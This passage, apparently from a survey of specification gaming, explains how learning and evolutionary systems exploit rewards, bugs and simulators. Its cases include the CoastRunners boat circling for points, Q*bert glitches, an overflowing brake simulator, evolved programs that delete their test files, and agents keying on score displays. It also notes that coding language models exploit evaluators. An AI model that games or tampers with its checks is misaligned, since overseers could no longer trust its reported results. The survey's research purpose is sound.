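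The organisms could use the fixed inputs to tell the test from normal life, so this case overlaps with the failures caused by cues in the observation. Removing the cue was not enough, because the test still measured a brief sample of behaviour, while Ofria cared about how fast the organisms replicated over their whole lives.

### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

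The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

Judged by that benchmark score alone, the agent would seem to race better than people. The problem is visible only in the boat's behaviour. The post does not include the learning algorithm or the number of training runs, so it is good evidence that this happened but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

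Accounts of the case also differ about where the reward came from. Krakovna and colleagues call the points for hitting targets a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward for steps that should lead towards the goal. But OpenAI describes them as the game's own points. On that account, the researchers used the game's existing score, expecting it to measure racing, and added no reward of their own.

### How discounting changes the best strategy

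Whether circling beats finishing can depend on how the training method adds up rewards. In an invented example that is not a model of CoastRunners, a boat earns 1 point per step while it is moving. If it crosses the finish line at step 100, it earns another 200 points and the race ends. If it circles instead, it can keep going for 1,000 steps.

Without discounting, circling earns 1,000 points and finishing earns 100 + 200 = 300. A search that compares whole-game totals will therefore prefer circling.

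Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards instead. If r_0 is the first reward, r_1 the second and so on, they aim for a high value of

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Stopping after 1,000 steps barely changes this, because later points are worth so little after discounting. For a boat that finishes, the points from the first 100 steps are worth (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 63.4, and the bonus is worth 200 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 73.9. The total is about 137, so finishing is now the better strategy.

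| Discount γ | Circling for 1,000 steps | Finishing at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.999 | 632 | 276 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 137 |

At the finish line, the boat can take the bonus or give it up and circle forever. At that step, the future points from circling are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 points when γ is 0.99, 199 when it is 0.995, and 999 when it is 0.999. A bonus of 200 is therefore just large enough to make finishing the better choice when γ is 0.995, but far too small when it is 0.999.

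Discounting makes finishing worth more than circling here only because of the numbers in the example. If the bonus were 50 points, finishing would be worth about 82, less than the roughly 100 from circling. With the original bonus but a race of 500 steps, finishing would be worth only 0.7 points more than circling, and an agent that had already learned to circle might never discover the difference.

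The time limit also affects which strategy scores higher. Without discounting, a limit of 250 steps would cap circling at 250 points, and finishing would win with 300. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a far longer limit in their experiments, which left a lot of time for loops that keep earning points, such as the one in Q\*bert where an agent repeatedly baits an enemy into jumping off the platform.

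### Reward clipping

*Reward clipping* also changes which strategy is best. It replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. DQN clips rewards so that training stays stable across games whose points have very different scales.

Clipping reverses the result of the boat example. On its last step, the finishing boat earns 1 point for moving and 200 for finishing, and clipping reduces the 201 points to 1. With γ = 0.99, finishing is now worth 63.4 points, while circling is still worth 100.

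Something similar seems to happen in Pac-Man. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) studied a DQN agent playing a version of the game with three kinds of item. Ordinary bricks are worth 1 point, four bonus bricks in the corners are worth 5 each, and a bonus box that occasionally appears is worth 100. With clipping, each item gives a reward of 1. If the agent has to pass up three ordinary bricks to reach the box, the detour raises its game score by 97 points but lowers its clipped reward by 2.

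Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states along with the network's estimates of their value. They then used a method called t-SNE to map the states so that those the network represents in similar ways appear close together. The states with a visible bonus box formed a group on the map, and the network gave them low values. Those values should have been high if they included the 100 points from the box.

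They attribute the low values to clipping, which is plausible, but they did not train a second agent without it. Clipping also cut the value of the bonus bricks from 5 to 1, yet the agent still collected all four at specific times and in a specific order. This may be because bonus bricks also make the ghosts harmless for a while, which clipping does not change, and an agent that survives longer can collect more bricks.

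In Seaquest, clipping shrinks the rewards for rescuing divers. A rescued diver is worth 50 points at first and up to 1,000 later in the game, but the player gets these points only after bringing six divers to the surface. An enemy is worth 20 to 90 points, which the player gets immediately. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the DQN agent never collected more than two divers and sometimes shot at them as if they were enemies. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. They attribute the agent's failure to both the clipping and the long delay before the reward.

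Evolved agents also did badly in Seaquest. The evolution strategy of Chrabaszcz and colleagues used neither clipping nor discounting, yet most of its runs settled into the shooting routine described earlier. Removing clipping and discounting does not help if the search gets stuck before it finds a higher-scoring strategy.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that without reward clipping, their agents concentrate on behaviour that brings higher rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, the best evolved agent hit the high-value mother-ship, which crosses the top of the screen from time to time, with 100% accuracy. In Alien, an evolved agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then waited where new enemies appeared, collecting points for eliminating them, though it could not detect when its invincibility ended.

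Ranking the agents by score has a different effect from clipping, because the mother-ship still adds its full value to a game's total before the agents are ranked. An agent that hits it can therefore outrank one that shoots several ordinary invaders.

Clipping creates a gap between the reward and the goal if the designer wants as many game points as possible. But it may help if the designer wants the agent to clear the screen of invaders, because full rewards may draw the agent away from that task. The Pac-Man and Space Invaders results do not show how large the effect of clipping is, because the agents also differ in their training method and their game. Measuring it would require training the same algorithm on the same game with and without clipping.

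### The robot that walked on its elbows

A surprising result can also be what the designer needed. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They planned to evolve thousands of different gaits in simulation so that, if the real robot broke a leg, it could try some of them and quickly find one that still worked.

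The MAP-Elites algorithm keeps the best solution of each type instead of a single overall winner. A gait's type depended on the share of time each of the robot's six feet spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, each with its own cell in a grid. The score was how far the simulated robot travelled in a set direction in five seconds.

The search started with 400 random controllers. It then repeatedly picked a controller from the grid, made a slightly altered copy, and simulated it. The copy took over the cell for its type of gait if the cell was empty or if the copy travelled farther than the controller already there. After 40 million simulations, the grid held about 13,000 gaits. On the undamaged physical robot, the method found gaits that were about 30% faster than a standard hand-designed one. When the robot had a broken or missing leg,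 the method usually found a working gait in about a minute.

One cell was for a robot that walked without any of its six feet ever touching the ground. The team assumed this was impossible, but the search filled the cell. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to focus on the steady gait, so the flip did not count against the robot.

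Lehman and colleagues, including Antoine Cully, class the gait as a legitimate solution. It was unexpected, but it served the goal of finding as many different ways to walk as possible, including ways that might work when the feet do not. Sims's falling creatures also satisfied their score as written, but they did not achieve his goal. A creative solution therefore differs from reward hacking in that it achieves the intended goal, whether or not anyone expected it.

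One way to apply this is to ask whether the designers would have ruled out the behaviour if they had thought of it beforehand. Sims would have ruled out falling, and he changed his test as soon as he saw the creatures do it. Cully's team had no reason to exclude elbow-walking from a collection of varied gaits.

The physical robot carries a depth camera on top, which it uses to estimate how far it has moved. According to Cully and colleagues, when damage makes the robot flip over, the camera can give a false reading of several metres forward or backward, which they count as zero. Walking upside down on its elbows might therefore earn the real robot no score, and it would be a poor choice for any task that needs the camera.

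Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts and proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. They add that researchers who only want to test a learning algorithm may not mind a loophole, since finding one shows that the algorithm is good at raising its score.

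In some cases, it is unclear whether the score rewarded the intended goal. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate and elegant solution. It is if the goal was to follow that trail, but a fixed count would fail on trails of other lengths, so it would be a poor way to follow trails in general.

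## When the search exploits faults in games, simulators and hardware

A search can also score well by exploiting faults in its environment, such as a bug in a game, a shortcut in a simulator's physics, or a quirk that chip designers ignore. These cases differ from those of Sims's creatures, which fell over in a simulator that did roughly what he wanted, and the CoastRunners boat, which circled in a game that counted its points correctly.

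### Why a search finds bugs

Game testers mostly try to play well. A search starts from random behaviour and varies it at random, so it tries many moves no tester would bother with. It also plays far more games. In the Atari experiments of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 798 slightly different networks played in every round, so a thousand rounds came to 798,000 games.

If a fault appears by chance in one game in 100,000, a tester who plays 100 games has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. In 798,000 games, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^798,000, which is more than 99.9%.

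A tester who sees a fault once may not be able to reproduce it. But if a fault raises a policy's score, an evolutionary search creates variations of that policy, and some of them will probably trigger the fault too.

A search is therefore good at finding bugs that raise the score. If a bug crashes the game or lowers the score, selection discards the policy that triggered it, and the researchers may never learn that the bug exists.

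A search can hide a fault by working around it. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm to a point in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, the arm's main motor no longer worked. The evolved networks slowly turned the elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The arm still reached its targets, and the only sign of the fault was that evolution took five times as long as before.

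### Baiting the snake in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one by landing on it, while a snake called Coily chases the player. Each cube is worth 25 points, and finishing the pyramid is worth another 3,100. Luring Coily over the edge earns 500 points, and flying disks at the sides of the pyramid let the player do this safely. A player who jumps off without a disk should lose a life.

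One of the policies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until Coily was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed, the agent got 500 points, and play continued. The agent repeated this over and over. Seven repetitions are worth more than the bonus for finishing the pyramid, and the agent never has to face the faster enemies of later rounds.

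Published accounts differ on why the agent didn't run out of lives. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that it lost a life each time but earned enough points for a new one by killing the enemy, which would make this a strategy within the rules. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, call it a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. The original paper therefore reports one strategy and one bug in Q\*bert, while the later collection reports two bugs.

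The bug is the better explanation. According to both the manual for Atari's *Q\*bert* and the Parker Brothers (1988) manual, players earn an extra life after the first five rounds and another for every four rounds after that. Points don't earn lives under this rule, so an agent that never leaves the first pyramid can't earn extra lives.

The Atari Compendium, a fan reference site, lists a very similar bug. A player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, doesn't lose a life and can pass 100,000 points without leaving the first pyramid. The site describes the evolved agent's trick as a variant in which the player jumps off to the left from the left-hand block just below the top.

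The distinction affects what needs to change. The designers would have to change the scoring if the game really gave a life for 500 points, but if it fails to register a death, the scoring can stay as it is and somebody needs to fix the game.

### A million points on a finished pyramid

Another evolved policy completed the first pyramid, which should have started the next round. Instead the platforms began to blink, and the agent hopped about, apparently at random, while its score rose to nearly a million points before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score was around 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it must have returned to zero about nine times.

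Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the longer version of their search three times on Q\*bert and tested each final network in 30 games.

| Run | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,094 |

The highest average, 263,242, is misleading because probably no single game ended anywhere near that score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the network which found the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. This is almost certainly the network in the top row. Its 30 scores add up to about 7.9 million points, so the eight games in which the bug worked must have averaged nearly a million each.

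In the middle run, by contrast, the network played almost the same game every time, even though each test began with a random number of idle steps. Points in Q\*bert come in multiples of 25, and the run's average score and standard deviation are consistent with 28 games ending on 16,675 and two on 16,650, a difference of one cube.

The million-point network had the same weights in all 30 games, and only the starting conditions varied. It evidently had no general method for triggering the bug, only a way of playing that worked from some starts. Selection also put limited pressure on it to become more reliable, because each copy played only one game per round. A copy that triggered the bug a quarter of the time would still rank at the top in any round when it succeeded.

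Only one of the three runs found the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran OpenAI's evolution strategy on Q\*bert three times, and its best average was 12,775. So if a search doesn't exploit a fault, that is weak evidence that the environment has none.

### What went wrong in the game

Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why the game failed to move on to the next round. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that it "certainly doesn't look right" (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). But he didn't know the Atari version's code, and doubted the arcade version would do the same.

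The emulator now seems unlikely to be the cause of the glitch, although some Atari players suspected it. In a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, a player reported reproducing the glitch on his own console by copying the agent's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. The Atari Compendium also describes tests on a real cartridge and an emulator. Without the slight pause before the first jump, a red Coily appears and the next round starts normally.

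If a timing difference of a fraction of a second can stop the bug from working, that could explain why the evolved network failed in 22 of its 30 test games. Nobody seems to have compared those failures with the eight successes to check.

In 2020, a user called ChildOfCv proposed the most detailed explanation, in another forum thread, started by LS650 (2018). When a round ends, the game counts down a bonus timer and moves on when the timer reaches zero. In the console's memory, this timer comes directly after a list of horizontal positions for objects on the rows of the pyramid. A separate bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. In the agent's game, the level ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above him. A double move would put Coily on a seventh row, which doesn't exist, so the game would write his position just past the end of the list, where the timer is stored.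 Because the game keeps overwriting the timer, the timer never reaches zero and the round never ends.

ChildOfCv called this just a theory and hadn't tested it by looking at the game's memory. It fits the recollection of a player in the other thread, who said that Coily was always on the board when he ran into the glitch, and that it had happened often enough for him to know it was a bug. The BBC reported that no human player was believed to have found the tricks, but his account suggests that this may be wrong. He was recalling old games after seeing the news, though, so his account is not strong evidence.

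### A brake that worked by overflow

In 1997 Robert Feldt used genetic programming to evolve controllers that stop an aircraft as it lands. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the controller sets the brake pressure on two drums that let the cable out. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, lists the requirements. The system must stop aircraft within 335 metres, at masses from 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and speeds from 30 to 100 metres per second. It must also keep the deceleration the pilot feels to 2.8 g or less and limit the forces on the cable and the aircraft.

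An aircraft that arrives at 100 metres per second needs an average deceleration of about 1.5 g to stop in that distance. Braking too gently lets it overrun, and braking too hard can injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. Every 10 metres, the control program sets a new pressure based on how much cable is out and how fast the drums are turning. A simulator calculates the resulting forces, and the program receives penalties for breaking the limits.

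Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

The fault was in how the simulator calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number that is too large can wrap round to zero, as the Q\*bert counter does after 99,999. The evolved programs created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force puts no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the programs got a perfect score.

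Suppose the simulator could store forces only up to 999 kilonewtons. Braking with 990 kilonewtons would earn a heavy penalty, while braking with 1,000 would earn none. A program that always applies a huge pressure needs no information about the aircraft's speed, so it is also much easier to evolve than a real controller. Lehman and colleagues don't explain how an aircraft that felt no force came to a stop. Perhaps the fault affected only the force that the simulator checked against the limits, not the force that slowed the aircraft.

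Feldt's published results show why a perfect score was suspicious. He ran the search 80 times, with 1,000 programs over 200 generations, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. These programs failed 13% of the landings on average, and the best one failed 3.9%.

In that experiment, Feldt wanted to produce many different controllers for the same task, so that a majority vote among three of them could correct the mistakes of one. If all three evolved in the same faulty simulator, they may all exploit the same fault, and the vote would not correct it. Feldt calls the evaluation environment a "single point of failure" and says it must be free from errors.

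Feldt (1999) later turned the problem into a method in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, which proposes evolving programs early in a project to find difficult inputs and requirements that need another look. Lehman and colleagues credit the aircraft experiment with helping to start search-based software engineering, which uses methods like evolution to test and design software. Testers now evolve inputs to reach parts of a program that no earlier test has run.

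### Programs that tampered with their tests

GenProg, the program-repair tool that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list, exploited a gap in the scoring. In another experiment with evolved repairs, the fault was in how the researchers had set up the test. They had stored the correct outputs in text files, and the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to the files' contents. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken.

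One program deleted all the files when it ran, including the targets its output was meant to be compared with. The fitness function gave full marks when it had no target, as might happen if it simply counted differences. Because every program used the same files, all the others then got perfect scores too, whether their repairs were good or bad.

The researchers had assumed that a program could only produce an output and could not change the test, but the programs ran with permission to delete files. Language-model systems that write code have exploited their evaluators in related ways.

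A limit on each program's processor time, meant to stop programs from running indefinitely, failed for a similar reason. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and because a sleeping program does no computation, they never reached the limit. Lehman and colleagues say that the researchers eventually got real repairs in all these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

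An evolved player can also win by crashing its opponents' software. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format let it choose squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that made such a move immediately. The other programs expanded their copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

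### Free energy in simulated physics

A physics simulator calculates motion in small time steps, and its errors can add energy that a real body would not have. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim, his simulator used the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate these steps. The method was accurate enough for ordinary movement, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

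A weight on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. At each step of length Δt, the Euler method updates the position x and the speed v from their old values:

x_new = x + v · Δt

v_new = v − ω² · x · Δt

Here ω measures how fast the weight swings. A real frictionless spring keeps its energy, but this calculation multiplies the energy by (1 + ω²Δt²) at every step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow swing of one cycle every six seconds (ω = 1) gains about 1% in a second. A swing of three cycles a second (ω = 20) gains 4% at every step, which multiplies its energy by about 50 in a second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the error grows with speed in the same way, so selection would tend to favour twitching.

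His creatures also exploited a bug in the collision code. If two parts of a creature's body touched at the corners in a certain way, the simulator threw the creature into the air, which was very useful when the score was jump height.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Some robots evolved to have just a few cells, and with the longer steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, and the robots moved quickly across the floor by vibrating. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

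Reinforcement learning finds such faults too. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which teams of hiders and seekers trained against each other in a simulated arena. The hiders got a reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers got one when they could see a hider. After many millions of games, the hiders began to build shelters out of movable boxes. The seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place.

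The seekers' next strategy surprised the researchers. A seeker pushed a box up to a locked ramp, climbed on top of the box and rode it across the arena to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the floor, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it could move the box too. OpenAI also saw hiders force ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects.

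Riding on boxes is a borderline case of exploiting a fault, because the movement rule worked as coded, but the researchers had assumed that agents would walk on the ground. The hiders eventually countered the exploit by learning to lock the boxes before the seekers could use them. Sims's and Cheney's creatures had no opponent, so their exploits lasted until somebody changed the simulator.

### Circuits that used the whole chip

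Running evolutionary search on a physical device avoids simulator errors because each candidate is tested under real physics. But the search can then use any physical effect in the device, including those that engineers normally ignore.

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. He evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small cells whose connections a user can change. After 5,000 generations, the circuit could tell the two signals apart perfectly.

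When he investigated how the circuit worked, he switched off all the cells that had no connection to the main circuit, and it performed worse. The isolated cells were apparently affecting the rest through some subtle electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip.

Engineers design digital circuits as if each cell were a switch that is either on or off and affects other cells only through wires. This convention makes circuits possible to understand, and designers take care to follow it. Thompson's search scored circuits only on how well the whole chip separated the two signals, so a circuit got the same credit whether it used the wires or electrical leakage between neighbouring cells.

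Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes an experiment to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a regularly repeating signal, on a board of transistors joined by programmable switches. Some of the evolved circuits produced the right kind of output by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating a signal themselves. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

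Bird and Layzell had not thought of the computers in the room as part of the experiment, and neither the score nor the circuit diagram included them. But the computers were running throughout the search, so a circuit could depend on them as much as on its own transistors. Such a circuit amplifies radio waves from nearby equipment and has nothing to amplify when there is no source nearby.

Thompson's circuit would be a poor design to copy on to other chips because the search tested circuits on only one chip, in roughly one set of surroundings. A design that would also work elsewhere got no extra score for it. The same problem arose with the coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level.

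Evolved software can also depend on the platform it runs on. Babak Hodjat tested a system that evolved sets of rules, and it solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. He expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution was correct in every possible case. The solution relied on the order in which the system happened to evaluate the rules, so it would probably fail on a system that used a different order.

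Lehman and colleagues treat Hodjat's rules and Thompson's circuit as legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations rather than as bugs. That is reasonable if the goal was to solve the problem on the available equipment. But Thompson's circuit would be useless to a manufacturer who needs a million identical chips to work in different climates.

Evolved hardware isn't always so fragile. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors, which had to drive towards a lamp. A well-known hand design steers by making slight turns to the left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun towards the light in loops. Looping worked better at high motor speeds and across differences between individual robots, and it made the robots less likely to get stuck in corners, even though it looks inefficient.

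Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible controller settings produced spinning, while the hand-designed controller needed a delicate balance. This probably also explains the robustness, because a slightly stronger motor has much the same effect as a slightly different setting. A strategy that works over a wide range of settings should therefore also work on a slightly different robot.

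## Agents that act on the score, the timer or the opponent

An agent that learns a video game from its screen receives everything shown there, including the score, the clock and the number of lives left. People can mostly ignore these while they play, but training can teach a network to use them if they help it pick rewarded actions.

### How a display gets into a policy

In a hypothetical platform game level, the agent always reaches a pit 12 seconds after the start and has to jump. One policy jumps when there is a pit ahead, while another jumps when the clock shows 12 seconds. Both clear the pit and earn the same reward.

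The clock rule may well be easier to learn, because the digits always appear in the same place and have the same shape, while pits vary in width, position and background. The reward depends only on whether the agent gets across, so it doesn't penalise the clock rule.

The clock also becomes a better predictor of the pit as training goes on. At first, the agent moves erratically and reaches the pit at a different time in every game. Once it plays consistently, it arrives at almost the same moment each time. Sticky actions probably don't help much, because a delay of a frame or two rarely changes the reading on a clock that counts seconds.

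On a new level with the pit somewhere else, the clock rule fails.

### Breakout's second screen

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. When the wall is gone, an identical one appears. Zahavy and colleagues point out that only the score distinguishes the second screen from the first. They put the maximum score at 896, or 448 per screen. The best agents of the time scored around 450, so they were clearing about one wall and getting almost nothing from the next.

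The true maximum score seems to be 864, the figure given in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Each of the two screens is then worth 432 points, so an agent that scores 450 has still only just cleared the first wall.

Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the agents had overfitted to the score. The score digits stood out in their saliency maps of the network's value estimates for several games, and they concluded that DQN bases its estimates partly on those pixels.

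They don't explain how this would hurt play on the second screen, but one possibility is that the network learns to predict low values whenever the score is high. On the first screen, a high score means that few bricks are left, so the ball rarely hits one and little reward is coming soon. When the second wall appears, the score is higher than ever, so the network would predict little reward even though the screen is full of bricks.

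A wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong move. If the score digits lower the predictions for moving left and moving right by the same amount, DQN's choice between them stays the same.

The same paper contains another possible explanation. When only a few bricks were left, the ball often settled into a fixed pattern of bounces that missed them, and the agent was stuck. An agent that struggles to finish the first wall gets little practice on the second. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the score pixels, which would help separate the two explanations, but they didn't report doing so.

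Later agents scored much higher. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists average Breakout scores of 697 for Agent57 and 831 for its successor, MEME. The agents in the 2021 attention paper reached 864 in their best games. If these agents also saw the score, as is usual, then a visible score doesn't stop a network from learning the second screen, and the stall at 450 is weak evidence of overfitting to the score.

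*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) has a clearer result about score displays, although its networks predict reward from the screen and don't play the game. The Seaquest network relied on the displayed score, and its predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. The Breakout network followed the ball, and removing the score made no difference because Breakout updates its displayed score one step after the reward arrives, too late to help predict it. The paper recommends removing the score display when testing methods that learn a reward function.

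### The Sonic timer

The evidence from Sonic is stronger because Song and colleagues changed what the agent could see. They trained policies on the 47 levels to a reward of about 5,000. The saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard with the timer, as well as clouds and background textures. The background scrolls backwards as Sonic moves forwards, so it also indicates how far he has got.

They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, with no Sonic, enemies or ground. It still reached a reward of about 5,000, because the training levels play out in much the same way each time and the agent can learn a schedule of moves, as the noise controllers could.

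It isn't obvious how one scoreboard can guide an agent through 47 different levels. The points and rings Sonic has collected may help the agent tell the levels apart. Running right and jumping often may also earn a fair amount of reward on many levels, whether or not the agent can see a clock. Comparing this agent with one that sees a blank screen would show how much the scoreboard adds.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. They did this with NatureCNN, a network similar to DQN's, and with the deeper IMPALA network. Both scored higher on the 11 test levels.

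| Network | Test reward with scoreboard | Test reward without scoreboard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | +8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | +10.6% |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains of 89 and 120 points are probably not due to chance. They show that the scoreboard was hurting performance on new levels.

However, the scoreboard explains only a small part of the agents' trouble with new levels. The policies earned about 5,000 in training and little more than 1,000 in testing. Covering the scoreboard closed about 2% of that gap for NatureCNN and 3% for IMPALA. The comparison is rough, because the test games began from various points within the levels, but most of the gap must have other causes. The moving background may be one, and the policies may also have memorised the layouts of the training levels.

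### One task shown in many ways

This kind of failure is hard to isolate in real games because a new level changes both the picture and the task. Song and colleagues built a simpler model in which only the picture changes, and they call the resulting failure *observational overfitting*.

The underlying task has a state s, such as the positions of all the objects, and fixed rules for movement and reward. The agent doesn't see s directly. On level θ it sees

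φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f shows the state the same way on every level, as with the sprites for Sonic and his enemies. The function g_θ shows it differently from level to level, as with the background. The function h combines their outputs into one observation.

On any single level, g_θ contains real information about the state, so a policy can use it to play well, which it can't do with random visual noise. g_θ is misleading only on other levels.

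Song and colleagues measure overfitting as the average reward on the training levels minus the average reward over all possible levels. A policy that ignores g_θ gets the same average reward on every level, so this difference is zero.

An invented example shows how a policy comes to depend on g. Suppose the state is a single number s, and the right action is −s, which pushes the system back towards zero. The agent sees two numbers, x and z, and its action is k₁x + k₂z. x always equals s, while z equals s on the training level and −s on a new level.

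| Weights (k₁, k₂) | Action on the training level | Action on the new level |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −s | −s |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −s | 0 |
| (0, −1) | −s | s |

All three policies are perfect in training. On the new level, the first still works, the second does nothing, and the third pushes the wrong way. If both weights start at zero, gradient training changes them by equal amounts and ends at (−0.5, −0.5), so half of the policy depends on the misleading number.

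Adding the second level to the training set fixes this. The action is right on both levels only if k₁ + k₂ = −1 and k₁ − k₂ = −1, so k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 0.

Song and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, called a linear quadratic regulator, with 100 numbers from f and 1,000 from g. In the simplest case, where the agent acts only once, they prove that gradient training from random starting weights always leaves some dependence on g. In experiments with longer tasks, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of misleading inputs.

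The gap shrank when they added extra linear layers to the policy, even though these didn't let it represent anything new. They suggest that larger networks push gradient training towards simpler policies. They also found that deeper or wider networks could do better on new levels in standard simulated control tasks, depending on the task and other details of the network.

They also tested whether networks could memorise levels by showing them only the output of g. No policy can do well on new levels from that output alone, so success in training has to come from memorisation. With the linear regulator as the underlying task, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even two. In that order, the three networks did progressively better on new levels of CoinRun.

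This suggests that the choice of network affects how strongly a policy depends on cues, but changing the network doesn't solve the problem. When Song and colleagues trained larger image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels, most scored the maximum of 10 in training, but the best averaged only about 6.5 on new levels. They say it is unclear whether their findings about network size apply to Q-learning or evolution strategies.

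### Why a better reward would not have helped

Like the two CoinRun policies described earlier, the three policies in the table of weights behave identically in training, so even a perfect reward would not select the first over the other two.

The same applies to the Sonic timer. A designer could improve the reward by basing it on finishing the level instead of moving right. But an agent that jumps when the clock shows 12 seconds gets over the pit just as well as one that looks at the pit, so both would earn the new reward. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling and finishing are different behaviours, so a designer could write a better reward that favours finishing.

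Policies can pick up cues even when they don't learn from reward at all. Some robots learn to follow spoken or written instructions by copying recorded actions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines the problem for such robots using four quantities. T is the task in the instruction, U is the visual information the robot needs to carry it out, Z is an irrelevant visual cue, and A is the action. The problem can arise when T and Z go together in training:

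Intended policy: π(A | U, T)

Shortcut policy: π(A | U, Z)

If every training example pairs task A with cue A and task B with cue B, a policy that follows the instruction and a shortcut policy that follows the cue behave identically in training. They behave differently only when the instruction and the cue don't match. If the instruction gives task A and the scene contains cue B, the shortcut policy does task B.

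*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a test of this kind in simulation. During training, each task was paired with a particular camera angle, and the test broke that pairing. One model never completed the task it was given. It scored 0.65 on a measure of how much a policy follows the task paired with the camera angle, where lower is better.

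### Running past the coin

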